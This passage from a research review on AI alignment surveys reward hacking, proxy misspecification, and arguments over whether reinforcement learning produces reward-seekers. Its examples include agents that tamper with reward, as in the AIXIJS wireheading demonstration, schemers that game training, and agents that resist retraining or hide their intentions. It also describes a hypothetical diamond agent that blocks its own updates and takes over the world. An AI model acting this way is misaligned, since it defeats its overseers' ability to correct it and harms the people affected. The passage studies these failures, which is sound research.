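The first condition tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute benefits people less than the last, or means giving up more of everything else. In one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's examples, the designer of a content recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but puts only two of these in the goal. Whichever two the designer chooses, the true value eventually falls below where it started.

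Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. One is to require the agent to keep every omitted attribute exactly as it is, so that any gain on its goal is a real gain. But designers would need a way to protect many things they haven't listed, and the rule can prevent useful change. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to touch the woodland can't plant anything on the landowner's 100 hectares.

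The other remedy is to keep updating the goal. At each stage, the person tells the agent to increase the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. With 10 hectares of orchard, another hectare adds about 0.16 to the value of the land, while losing a hectare of woodland subtracts about 0.05, so "plant more orchard" is a good instruction until the two areas are equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each stage brings an improvement if the agent doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for the person to keep up. The agent must also let the person change its goal, but an agent that protects its current goal has a motive to prevent this.

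Real systems may pursue partly what the designer wants and partly what the designer measures. Wang and Huang (2026) model this mixture in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, building on work in economics by Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who showed that workers shift effort towards tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into whatever goes unmeasured than the best possible division would. This distortion is unavoidable in their model, but it can be small. For example, if the land agent gives orchard full weight and woodland half weight, it plants 80 hectares and leaves 20, for a value of 13.4.

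Wang and Huang expect it to grow as agents get more tools. Every pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, so the number of qualities that matter grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If developers' spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities they measure falls towards zero.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues ask whether a proxy could be imperfect and still safe. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. If $J_1(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ according to the proxy and $J_2(\pi)$ is the same according to the true reward, the pair is hackable if there are two policies for which

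$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, a change that looks like an improvement on the proxy could make things worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner would prefer. If it rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

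The first proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can also act at random, it could clean the kitchen every time and the attic nine times out of ten. This scores 0.9 on the proxy and has a true value of 1.9, while cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both measures, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can choose from all randomised policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank the policies in the same order or one of them is constant. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't remove the problem.

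The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of a policy's visit counts, meaning how often it takes each action in each state. Two different weighted sums rise in different directions, so within any region of policies that has some volume, some step raises one and lowers the other. A finite set of policies has no volume, and Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for such a set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this second theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line.

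These results set a very high standard. A hackable proxy may not lead to hacking in practice, because training may never find the policies on which the proxy and the true reward disagree. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues, for proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy counts as hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

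Even so, the strict result matters if we hope to give an agent a narrow task without describing everything else that people value. If we treat the narrow goal as a proxy for those broader values, it will be hackable. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

A correct goal can fail in a similar way if the world model is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, apart from trivial cases, if the set of policies is large enough, any two models that rank policies differently will put some pair of policies in opposite orders. Unlike with rewards, limiting the agent to finitely many policies doesn't guarantee that such reversals can be avoided. However, the paper derives a planning horizon within which reversals stay below a chosen size.

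### How many bits a safe goal needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer must tell a very capable agent about human preferences for its goal to be safe. They call a goal consequentialist if it scores outcomes and ignores how the agent reached them. Such goals are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. In their model, an outcome can be a stream of observations or a state of the world, so the argument applies equally to observation-based and world-based goals.

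The true reward $r^*$ gives each outcome a score between $-1$ and 1. The designer sends the agent a message about $r^*$, and the agent uses it to construct a proxy reward $\hat r$. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. That policy's expected true reward, $\hat V$, measures how well this turns out.

To define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare $\hat V$ with two baselines. The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the best expected result from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, $\bar V$, is the best expected result when a fully informed agent maximises a reward function chosen without any such information.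 A superintelligent robot with a random goal, for instance, would rearrange the world in ways that nobody wanted.

In the intended cases, $\bar V$ and the standard deviation $\bar\sigma$ of the true reward around it are both close to 0, while $V_0$ is well above 0. The designer sets a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$, and any result below it counts as a catastrophe. The term is relative, so a catastrophe may be much less severe than the end of the world.

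Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its goal is to keep outages low and pass simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them. The number of outages really does fall, but the grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designer could rule out this trick after discovering it, but there are too many others to list in advance.

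The main theorem sets a minimum on $I(r^*; \hat r)$, the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward. If $\hat V$ is at least $V^\dagger$, then

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \geq \frac{1}{p}\, D\big(V^\dagger \,\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big)$$

$p$ measures attainability. In each environment, a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome with some maximum probability. Averaging this maximum over the environments the agent might be in gives one value per outcome, and $p$ is the largest of these values. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips with the given probabilities of heads. $D$ is large when a randomly chosen goal would almost never lead to an acceptable result.

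For example, if $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, $D$ is about 4 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits (half a megabyte) about the designer's preferences. If $p$ is one in a billion, it must contain at least half a gigabyte.

The division by $p$ arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. In a simplified version of the proof, a random process sorts all outcomes into $1/p$ batches, and only one batch turns out to be attainable. The agent chooses the outcome in that batch with the highest proxy reward. Since the designer doesn't know which batch it will be, the top outcome in nearly every batch has to be safe, which requires separate information for each batch.

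Half a gigabyte would be manageable, but Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one complete outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative, since no one has measured either quantity for a real system.

The most important assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learns one outcome is good therefore learns nothing about any other, even one that differs only in the position of a single apricot. Human preferences clearly don't fit this assumption. A second theorem allows known groups of outcomes, with the same reward within each group, and replaces $p$ with the attainability of a whole group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly changes the answer, because similar outcomes will usually be about equally attainable.

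That argument works for groups of nearly identical outcomes, where an agent can reach either all of them or none. It is less convincing for a broad group, such as all the futures in which the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt. If a capable agent could nearly always reach some outcome in such a group, $p$ would be close to 1 and the theorem would require only a few bits. How bad the problem is therefore depends largely on whether people's preferences divide the future into a few broad regions or a vast number of small ones.

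Two other assumptions are also important. The first is that what people want is independent of what is attainable, although people presumably formed many of their preferences around the world they live in. The second is that the designer fixes the goal before the agent learns about the environment. Marklund and colleagues regard continual learning of preferences as a promising way to relax this second assumption, since the agent could then ask about outcomes it was unsure of.

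They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Instead of always choosing the policy with the highest proxy reward, the agent chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies that maximises

$$\lambda \sum_\pi P(\pi)\, \hat R(\pi) - D(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

$\hat R(\pi)$ is the expected proxy reward, and $P_0$ is the uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies. The second term penalises the agent for moving away from $P_0$. A larger $\lambda$ means more optimisation. Unless the best uninformed policies are always equally good, the agent can do better than $V_0$ with some proxy and some $\lambda$, however few bits the designer can send.

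The landowner's case has the same pattern, since the agent leaves the owner better off if it stops before reaching 90 hectares. But the theorem doesn't show how to find the right $\lambda$ or how large the benefit is. Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways, by penalising a language model for moving far from its pretrained version or stopping training early. Both methods also limit how useful the system can become.

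### Means mistaken for ends

Learning the goal from people's choices raises a further problem, because people often choose things as a means to something else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook more vegetables. If she wants to be healthy and dislikes vegetables, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

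In the technical sense, reward is how good a situation is in itself, while value also includes what the situation is likely to lead to. Marklund and colleagues use a world with three states to show how much harm confusing the two can do. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. At each step, it has a small chance $\varepsilon$ of moving to an intermediate state, which has a reward of $-1$. From there, it can stay or go on to the final state, which has a large reward $M$ and leads straight back to the common state.

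Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 200$. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 199, or about 1.95 per step. Suppose also that the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of 10, because people were pleased whenever the agent reached it. On the proxy, going round the cycle earns about 2.1 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 10, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is then $-1$ per step, the worst possible.

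Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their example, mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. They also prove that a standard method of learning rewards from human choices can learn value instead of reward. This happens when people consider the future as they compare single steps, but the method assumes that they don't.

The theorem about severe harm covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and the agent can stay in an unpleasant state that normally leads to the best ones.

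### Candidate quantities

Researchers have considered quantities ranging from a count of physical objects to everything that people would want on reflection.

| Quantity | What it gets right | How maximising it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A simple physical quantity, such as the amount of diamond | It has a precise definition that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion | Everything else becomes raw material |
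| Human approval | It reflects values that nobody has written down | Flattery and hidden harm can raise it |
| Measured welfare, such as health or income | It depends on results, not opinions | The measure improves at the expense of what it leaves out |
| Human empowerment | The designer needs no list of what people want | It counts options that nobody wants and discourages using them up |
| Idealised human preferences | They include whatever people would care about on reflection | Nobody knows how to work them out |

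Approval can be a goal about the actual world if the agent aims for a person to really approve, whether or not a button registers it. But an agent can gain approval by changing what people believe as well as what happens to them. Wang and Huang use their model to explain why language models flatter users. If the people who rate answers struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a pleasing but wrong one, the reward gives satisfaction more weight than the designer would, and the language model puts too much effort into pleasing people.

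David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, proposed something closer to measured welfare in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn mainly from grounded rewards, which are signals from the environment such as exam results, profits, energy use and health measurements. A neural network would choose and combine these signals to suit each user's request. If a user asked for help improving their fitness, it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Users would also say how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the reward in response.

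Steven Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that an agent seeking more steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise endlessly on pain of death. An agent seeking more hours of sleep for the user could drug them. A goal about the user's actual steps would rule out the paint shaker, because no one would be walking, but it would not prevent the forced exercise, because those steps are real.

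Silver and Sutton propose correcting such failures through user feedback. Byrnes accepts that developers can fix today's agents by switching them off, changing the reward and trying again, and he expects this to keep working for some time. It stops working when an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it, perhaps by hiding its intentions. Feedback also makes the user's satisfaction the higher-level goal, so it has the same problems as approval.

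In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects specification failures to become serious again because programmers write reinforcement learners' reward functions in code rather than natural language. His argument applies less clearly to Silver and Sutton's proposal, whose reward function is a neural network that could take the user's words into account. But that network would still be a proxy.

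Empowerment measures how much control people have over their future. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as the largest amount of information that a person's actions $A$ can carry about a later state $S'$:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Someone who can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable results has three bits of empowerment. An agent that maximised people's empowerment would have a reason to keep them alive, healthy and free to move around, without being told that they value these things. But doubling the number of results a person can bring about adds one bit even if nobody wants the new ones. Eating an apricot removes the option of eating it later, so the agent might discourage that, along with other choices that are hard to reverse, such as having a child. With several people, the designer would also have to decide what to do when giving one person more control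 leaves another with less.

Idealised preferences are the most ambitious candidate. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 version, coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. In principle, this goal leaves out nothing that matters to people, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't apply to it. Marklund and colleagues' result on bits may not apply either, since the agent would learn from people what the goal requires instead of being told in advance.

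The difficulty is then in specifying how to idealise people's preferences. People might reach different conclusions depending on what they learned first, and might still disagree however much they learned. A designer would have to choose a starting point, an order of learning and a way to combine the results, and no observation would show which choices were right. The agent would also have to find people's preferences in its world model. If any of these steps went wrong, it would again be maximising a proxy.

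### Stopping short of the maximum

Since every candidate is flawed, a designer may prefer an agent that doesn't fully maximise its goal. One approach is to make the agent uncertain about the goal. Suppose the land agent knows the orchard matters but thinks there is a 50% chance that the woodland does. It then maximises $\sqrt{a} + 0.5\sqrt{b}$ and leaves 20 hectares of woodland, for a true value of 13.4. If it thought the chance was 10%, it would still leave about one hectare, for a true value of 10.9.

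Uncertainty also gives the agent a reason to consult the owner. With even odds, acting on its own gives an expected value of about 11.2, while asking first and then doing whatever is best gives about 12.1. The agent would give up nearly 0.9 of value to hear the answer. But this works only if the agent has considered that woodland might matter, and it has no reason to ask once it is sure. If it becomes sure of the wrong goal, it is no different from a maximiser that had that goal from the start.

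Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how unusual the agent's choices can be. The designer supplies a base distribution of actions, such as those that people take in similar situations. The agent ranks these actions by its goal and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Each action is then at most $1/q$ times as likely as in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, however wrong the goal is.

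If landowners usually have between 30 and 70 hectares of orchard, with every amount equally common, an agent that picks from the top 10% of amounts will choose between 66 and 70 hectares. The land is then worth about 13.9, close to the best possible, although the goal still leaves out woodland.

However, the agent rarely does anything much better than the best of what people already do, so it would be unlikely to find a cure that no one has thought of. The guarantee also weakens as the agent makes more choices. If one in a million ordinary actions is disastrous and $q$ is 1%, the risk is at most one in 10,000 for a single choice, but it could reach almost 10% over 1,000 separate choices. Halving $q$ makes the agent more effective but doubles the limit on harm.

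Pessimism, which can deter an agent from testing its reward, can also apply to the goal. The agent then judges each plan by the plausible goal that gives it the lowest score, which can protect things the designer forgot to mention. If the plausible goals are $\sqrt{a}$ and $\sqrt{b}$, the agent divides the land equally, which is the best outcome for the owner. But the result depends heavily on which goals are listed and how they are scored. If the goals are instead $\sqrt{a}$ and $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, the first gives the lower score whenever there is any woodland, so the agent fells all of it.

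The designer could instead score each goal by how much a plan improves on the present. With $\sqrt{a}$ and $\sqrt{b}$ on the list, planting an orchard lowers one of them and leaving the land alone lowers neither, so the agent leaves it alone. For a landowner who started with 10 hectares of orchard, $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$ would stay at 12.6 when 14.1 was available.

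## Arguments about whether training instils the goal it rewards

A designer who has chosen a goal still has to get a system to pursue it. If the system is a trained network, the designer can only reward behaviour that fits the goal and see what kind of network results. Researchers disagree about whether that network will pursue reward, something in the world that usually accompanied reward during training, or something else.

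### What a reward does to a network

Policy-gradient methods, a standard family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, treat the network as a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in situation $s$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The network attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a total reward $R$, and the training algorithm moves the weights a small step in the direction

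$$R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Each term in the sum is the direction to move the weights to make the network's action at step $t$ more likely. The reward sets the size and sign of the weight update, so a positive reward makes everything the network did in the attempt more likely in similar situations, and a negative one makes it less likely. The network never has to receive the reward as an input or predict it.

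A very small network shows what this leaves open. Suppose it decides whether to act by adding up two considerations: $x_A$, how strongly it represents that the action will put an apricot on the plate, and $x_R$, how strongly it represents that the action will bring reward. It acts with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_A x_A + w_R x_R)}}$$

Both weights start at 0, so $p$ is 0.5. The network places an apricot and earns a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, the update adds $(1-p)\,x_A$ to $w_A$ and $(1-p)\,x_R$ to $w_R$. If the network was representing the apricot ($x_A = 1$) but not reward ($x_R = 0$), then $w_A$ rises to 0.5 and $w_R$ stays at 0. The network now places apricots 62% of the time and earns more reward, but the prospect of reward has no influence on it. If it had been representing reward but not the apricot ($x_A = 0$, $x_R = 1$), its behaviour would have improved just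 as much, but the apricot would have no influence.

### Learned optimisers

Training searches possible networks for one that scores well. That network may itself search, for example by comparing plans, and it then needs its own standard for ranking them. In a theory from 2019, such a network is called a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, and its standard need not match the one that guided training. Vladimir Mikulik, who helped develop the theory, summarised this as "Utility ≠ Reward", where "utility" is whatever the trained network pursues.

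Mikulik's main example is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants. But if people cared about that directly, many more would donate eggs and sperm. Mikulik also imagines an agent that learns to reach the exits of mazes in which every exit is a red door. In a new maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, it might go to the doors, go to the red objects or flounder. Researchers later saw an agent make this kind of mistake in a game about collecting a coin. Besides this ambiguity, a network with limited computing power may learn a proxy for the rewarded goal because the proxy is easier to compute.

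Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, observe that rival predictions about what powerful systems will want share a justification, since a system with any of these motivations would behave in ways that training favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, sorts the main candidates into three families, which might look like this in the apricot room:

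| Family | What the system wants | Why it places apricots in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | high reward, or to be the version that developers deploy | apricots earn reward |
| Schemer | something that it could get through being deployed | good scores keep it in the running |
| Kludge | a mixture, such as fruit on plates and pleased people | its wants usually coincide with a high score |

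This approach predicts what training selects for. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the approach leaves out how a system's motives might change once the system reflects on them.

### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward is better understood as something that shapes a network than as a description of the goal the network should have. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In the apricot room, such an agent would choose a pressed button and an empty plate over an apricot that nobody sees.

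Turner expects reward to be at most a secondary motive. An agent putting rubbish in a bin is mostly representing rubbish and bins, so a reward strengthens the influence of those concepts on its behaviour. Once they guide its decisions, the agent has a reason not to press its reward button, because doing so would train it to press the button again and less rubbish would reach the bin. A less capable agent might press the button by chance before it could foresee this, so Turner suggests keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee it.

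Training selects for high reward, which might be expected to produce agents that seek reward. Turner replied that it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the only red object in a maze. This reply depends on a perfect correlation, and a commenter on the essay pointed out that reward won't always match task completion unless the designers take extraordinary care. If the person with the button sometimes mistakes a wax apricot for a real one, a network that responds to what this person will accept gets more reward than one that responds only to fruit, which is a reason to expect training to favour it. Turner answered that this explains why such a network would score well but not how the updates would produce it. In the small network, for example, the update can't raise $w_R$ while $x_R$ is 0.

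Language models may already have some tendency to think about reward before reinforcement learning begins, because their training text discusses graders and rewards. Turner conceded in 2025 that the original essay had missed this, that reinforcement learning may well strengthen such thoughts, and that the question has to be settled by evidence. Højmark and colleagues measured a rise in reward-seeking in a language model, which is some evidence for this strengthening. Turner had also limited the argument to methods that don't plan with an explicit world model, and exempted AIXI. That limit is uncertain, because a method without a planner can train a network that plans internally.

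### Learning what counts as success

Michael Cohen thinks an agent has to seek reward deliberately to do well across a wide enough range of tasks. For instance, an agent that plays one new video game after another has to test ideas about what causes its score in each one. In an exchange quoted in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an objector said that people do this by starting with expectations about what success in a game looks like and revising them. Cohen answered that when reward measures success, finding out what causes success is the same as finding out what causes reward. An agent that found this strategy useful in games would consider it elsewhere and find that it worked there too.

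The argument is convincing about the games, but it shows less about what the agent wants afterwards. People who try to score points in an arcade don't usually keep trying after they leave. The strategy also requires the agent to see its score as it plays, which a network can't do if its reward goes only to the training algorithm.

Variety could favour reward-seeking even without a visible score. Suppose the small network has 100 tasks. Each has its own consideration, like the apricot, with a strength of 1, while the thought of reward is present in all of them with a strength of only 0.2. The algorithm adds up the updates from one successful attempt at each task. Each task's own weight rises to 0.5 and contributes 0.5 to the decision. The weight on reward rises by 0.1 a hundred times, to 10, and contributes $10 \times 0.2 = 2$. Four-fifths of the network's inclination to do any of the tasks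 now comes from the prospect of reward. With $N$ tasks and a strength of $x$, reward has the larger influence when

$$N x^2 > 1$$

so the break-even point here is 25 tasks. But the calculation would come out the same for any consideration that all the tasks share, including "do what the instructions ask".

*Physics of RL* (2026) describes a more detailed model, in which a system can do each task with or without reasoning about reward and could eventually master it either way. Whichever approach the system uses more improves faster, and skills carry over between similar tasks. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as direct skill, training on a wide enough variety of tasks makes it dominate, even from a very low starting point. The model makes some unrealistic assumptions, such as that direct practice at a task never improves the system's ability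 to do it by reasoning about reward. The essay proposes experiments to test the model but doesn't report any.

The starting point matters in both models. In the small network, a thought of reward with a strength of 0.1 instead of 0.2 would take 100 tasks to break even. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this as a rich-get-richer effect. The strategies a model tries first get reinforced first, so the goal it ends up with may depend on habits it acquired before any reinforcement learning.

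### When training continues

Laboratories want systems that can work for weeks and learn as they go. Wyeth argued in 2026 that such systems would have an incentive much like AIXI's. The training algorithm would probably update them many times during a task, and a capable system could tell from the updates how it was doing. Developers might also find it useful to show it the reward directly. A commenter on Mikulik's essay had illustrated the drawback of showing the reward by imagining that our ancestors saw a small light whenever they did something that increased their number of descendants. They would have made better decisions, but they might have come to care about the light.

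Wyeth lists three ways in which a system trained like this could still end up pursuing something else:

- After deployment, reward might no longer change the system as it did in training, so whatever the system was optimising might stop making sense.
- A much more capable system might reflect on itself and stop caring about reward, perhaps because it realised that reward was just another part of the physical world. It could keep earning reward to avoid correction until it had a chance to act.
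- The system might have preferred a proxy all along, and the proxy might have matched reward until something changed, such as the year or the president.

Discussions with Cohen have made Wyeth less worried about the second and third possibilities. By then, training would have pushed the system towards reward across many changes of task and setting. Wyeth asks why a change of date could break the system's goal without also breaking its abilities.

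One answer is that these two kinds of error are corrected differently. A system that misjudges how objects fall will fail at its next task, whatever its goal is. A system that switches from pursuing reward to pursuing apricots can predict and plan as well as before, so only a loss of reward would correct it. Continual training would provide that correction, but only for as long as the system allowed it. Wyeth doesn't recommend building such systems, and a member of Wyeth's lab, AIXI Labs, said the lab would if anything argue against training language models to be more like AIXI.

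### Byrnes's planner and its editor

Turner's argument is mainly about networks with no built-in planner. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about agents that do have one. Such an agent learns a model of the world and a set of values for the things in that model, then chooses plans that lead to things it values. It cannot look up the reward for a plan it hasn't tried.

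Byrnes pictures training as an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. When an event brings more or less reward than the agent predicted, the demon adjusts the value of whatever the agent was thinking about. It follows simple rules, without understanding what the desires mean. The whole system might count as reward-maximising, but the part that makes the plans pursues its current desires. Those could include reward, if the agent was thinking about reward when the demon made an adjustment, but the demon raises the value of other things too.

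The order of learning also matters. Suppose an agent discovers early that an apricot on the plate brings a reward of 1. The demon raises the apricot's value until it equals 1, then stops because no prediction error remains. If the agent later learns about the memory register that records the 1, the register gains no value, because the apricot already accounts for the reward. Psychologists call this effect blocking. If the agent had noticed both equally from the beginning, each would have reached a value of 0.5.

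In the first case, the agent has no reason to write a 1 to the register. In the second, it has what Byrnes calls a weak wireheading drive, meaning it wants more reward, other things being equal, but also cares about apricots. But blocking is fragile. If the agent ever wrote to the register while the plate was empty, it would receive an unpredicted reward, and the register would start to gain value.

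Whether an agent would avoid a reward that would change its goals can depend on how its planner is designed. Turner's essay describes an agent that has always received a reward of 1 for raspberries and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. Turner thinks the agent could avoid the maze because it foresees that eating the blueberry would train it to want blueberries. A commenter on the essay replied that an agent able to predict this would also predict the larger reward and pursue it, and offered to bet that EfficientZero, an existing planning system, would do so. Another commenter pointed out that learned values steer the planner and may not match the reward. Both sides could be right, since a planner that adds up predicted rewards would enter the maze, but one that relies on values learned from raspberries might not.

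Byrnes still thinks controlling a robot with a reward button would be a bad idea, even though the robot might not want to seize the button. An agent that wants to keep its desires has a motive to sabotage the demon that edits them, unless the demon has also made it want the editing to continue.

### What the human case shows

Both sides appeal to human beings, but they use different analogies. Mikulik treats evolution as the training process and descendants as the reward. Turner and Byrnes instead place training within a single lifetime and treat a signal in the brain as the reward.

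Evolution shows that selecting for something need not produce creatures that want it. But our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not attach a desire to it, whereas a language model already has a concept of reward. A commenter on Turner's essay added that people do seem to want thriving grandchildren, and that further selection would strengthen this desire.

Learning within a single lifetime is a closer analogy to reinforcement learning. Most people care about things beyond their own pleasure. Turner thinks they learn to care about things such as their dogs through reinforcement, and then don't want to become people who care only about stimulation. Even so, Turner guesses that most people who weren't very hungry would rather have the pleasure of a pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure.

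Cohen objects that people are not pure reinforcement learners. For example, they feel attracted to others before any experience could have rewarded the attraction. If many human goals are innate, those goals don't depend on a signal that anyone could tamper with, and there is no reason to expect people to pursue reward at all costs. Cohen suspects that even our distaste for empty pleasures, such as chewing food and spitting it out, is innate. Turner's side had argued that genes could hardly locate a concept such as death in a brain that learns its own concepts. Cohen replies that sexual attraction proves genes can do something of the kind, however hard it seems.

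In Byrnes's model, the brainstem has its own simple way of processing what the senses detect, and it also receives learned predictions such as "this plan will lead to eating salt". It can then make the plan attractive when the body is short of salt. People still learn by reinforcement in this model, but evolution shaped the reward to depend partly on a person's own thoughts. A developer who wanted the same result would have to design something equivalent.

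The human case therefore shows that a learner partly shaped by reward can come to care about other things, but not how likely this is for a network without our innate drives. Even innate drives may not be enough, since the rats that starved while stimulating their own brains had an innate drive to eat. Turner could answer that the rats, unlike people, couldn't foresee what pressing the lever would do to them. But then the human case is a precedent only for agents that acquire foresight before they get access to the reward.

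### An agent that cares about diamonds

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner sketches how ordinary training might produce an agent that cares about real diamonds, a goal described on Arbital as hard to specify.

1. A network learns general concepts, including diamond, by predicting large amounts of data. It then learns to act by imitating people, some of whom are looking for diamonds.
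2. Policy-gradient training rewards the agent for approaching diamonds and penalises it for approaching other things, such as sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects. The concept of a diamond separates the good cases from the bad ones, so the updates strengthen its influence. The agent doesn't yet know about its training, so it can't game it.
3. The agent moves on to mazes, chess and harder tasks, each of which ends near a diamond. Its planning skills develop around the interest it already has.
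4. Eventually the agent understands its own training. It wants to keep caring about diamonds, so it prevents updates that would change this.

The agent then takes over the world, kills everyone and makes vast numbers of diamonds. Turner accepts this outcome because the exercise was meant to instil a particular value, however bad. The agent also acquires weaker interests in power, games, approval and reward. It doesn't need an exact definition of diamond, since it aims for typical examples.

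Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised the plan in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. He argued that training focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot, and that teaching it to think would mean rewarding it in situations that demand thought, which would encourage other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He also expected that such an agent would probably end up making something other than diamond. Turner replied that a pure diamond maximiser was the wrong thing to aim for. This reply addresses the complaint that the agent's interests would be mixed, but not the worry that a powerful agent might act on the wrong ones.

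Another objection is that the trainers will make mistakes, and the network might learn to predict these instead of tracking diamonds. Turner considers a few mistakes harmless because each only slightly strengthens some other habit. Friedl and colleagues' theorem supports the objection if training continues until the network has learned the pattern in the mistakes and scores as well as possible. Turner's story works only if the agent starts protecting its interest in diamonds before then. Turner also lists problems the sketch leaves open, including whether an agent that thought it was a robot would still know what "near a diamond" meant after discovering it was running on a server farm.

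### World-based goals that nobody chose

If Turner is right, goals about the actual world can arise without anyone specifying them, because training updates strengthen the influence of concepts the network already uses, many of which are about things in the world. Nobody would have to predict how the network will represent an apricot or write a function that finds it.

But the designer wouldn't have chosen the goal either. An agent trained in the apricot room might want apricots on plates, round orange things on plates, a tidy table or a contented person in the next room. These goals are all about the world, and none would give the agent the reward-maximiser's motive to press the button. A more powerful agent would behave very differently depending on which of them it had.

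Designers can influence which goal an agent learns, for instance by adding wax apricots and broken cameras to its training, much as Turner adds sapphires. A commenter on Turner's essay argued that improving the reward remains the most powerful way to influence the goal, even if reward doesn't define it. Turner answered that nobody knows how a given pattern of rewards affects the goals a network learns, so it is hard to tell whether a change to the reward is an improvement.

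A mistaken goal of this kind could also be harder to correct than reward-seeking. Designers can redirect a reward-seeker by changing what they reward, as long as they control the reward. An agent that has come to want round orange things on plates would do its job well until the designers asked for pears, and would then have a reason to resist retraining.

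## Experiments with small simulated agents

In a simulation, the experimenter always knows the true state of the world, such as whether an apricot is on a plate. The experimenter can therefore count exactly how often an agent tampers, and can move a single object to find out which goal the agent learned. Researchers ran most of the basic experiments between 2016 and 2022, with agents that moved around grids and simple video games.

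### A tile that rewrites the reward

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents a version of AIXI small enough to run in a web browser. This version considers a limited set of possible worlds instead of every computable one, and it plans by sampling possible futures. The agent's usual task is to find a tile in a maze that dispenses reward. In one demonstration, the maze also contains a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors so that every later reward reads about $10^{16}$.

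The agent could plan six steps ahead. It explored normally until the special tile was within six steps, then went straight to it. After that, every action brought the maximum reward and the agent did nothing useful.

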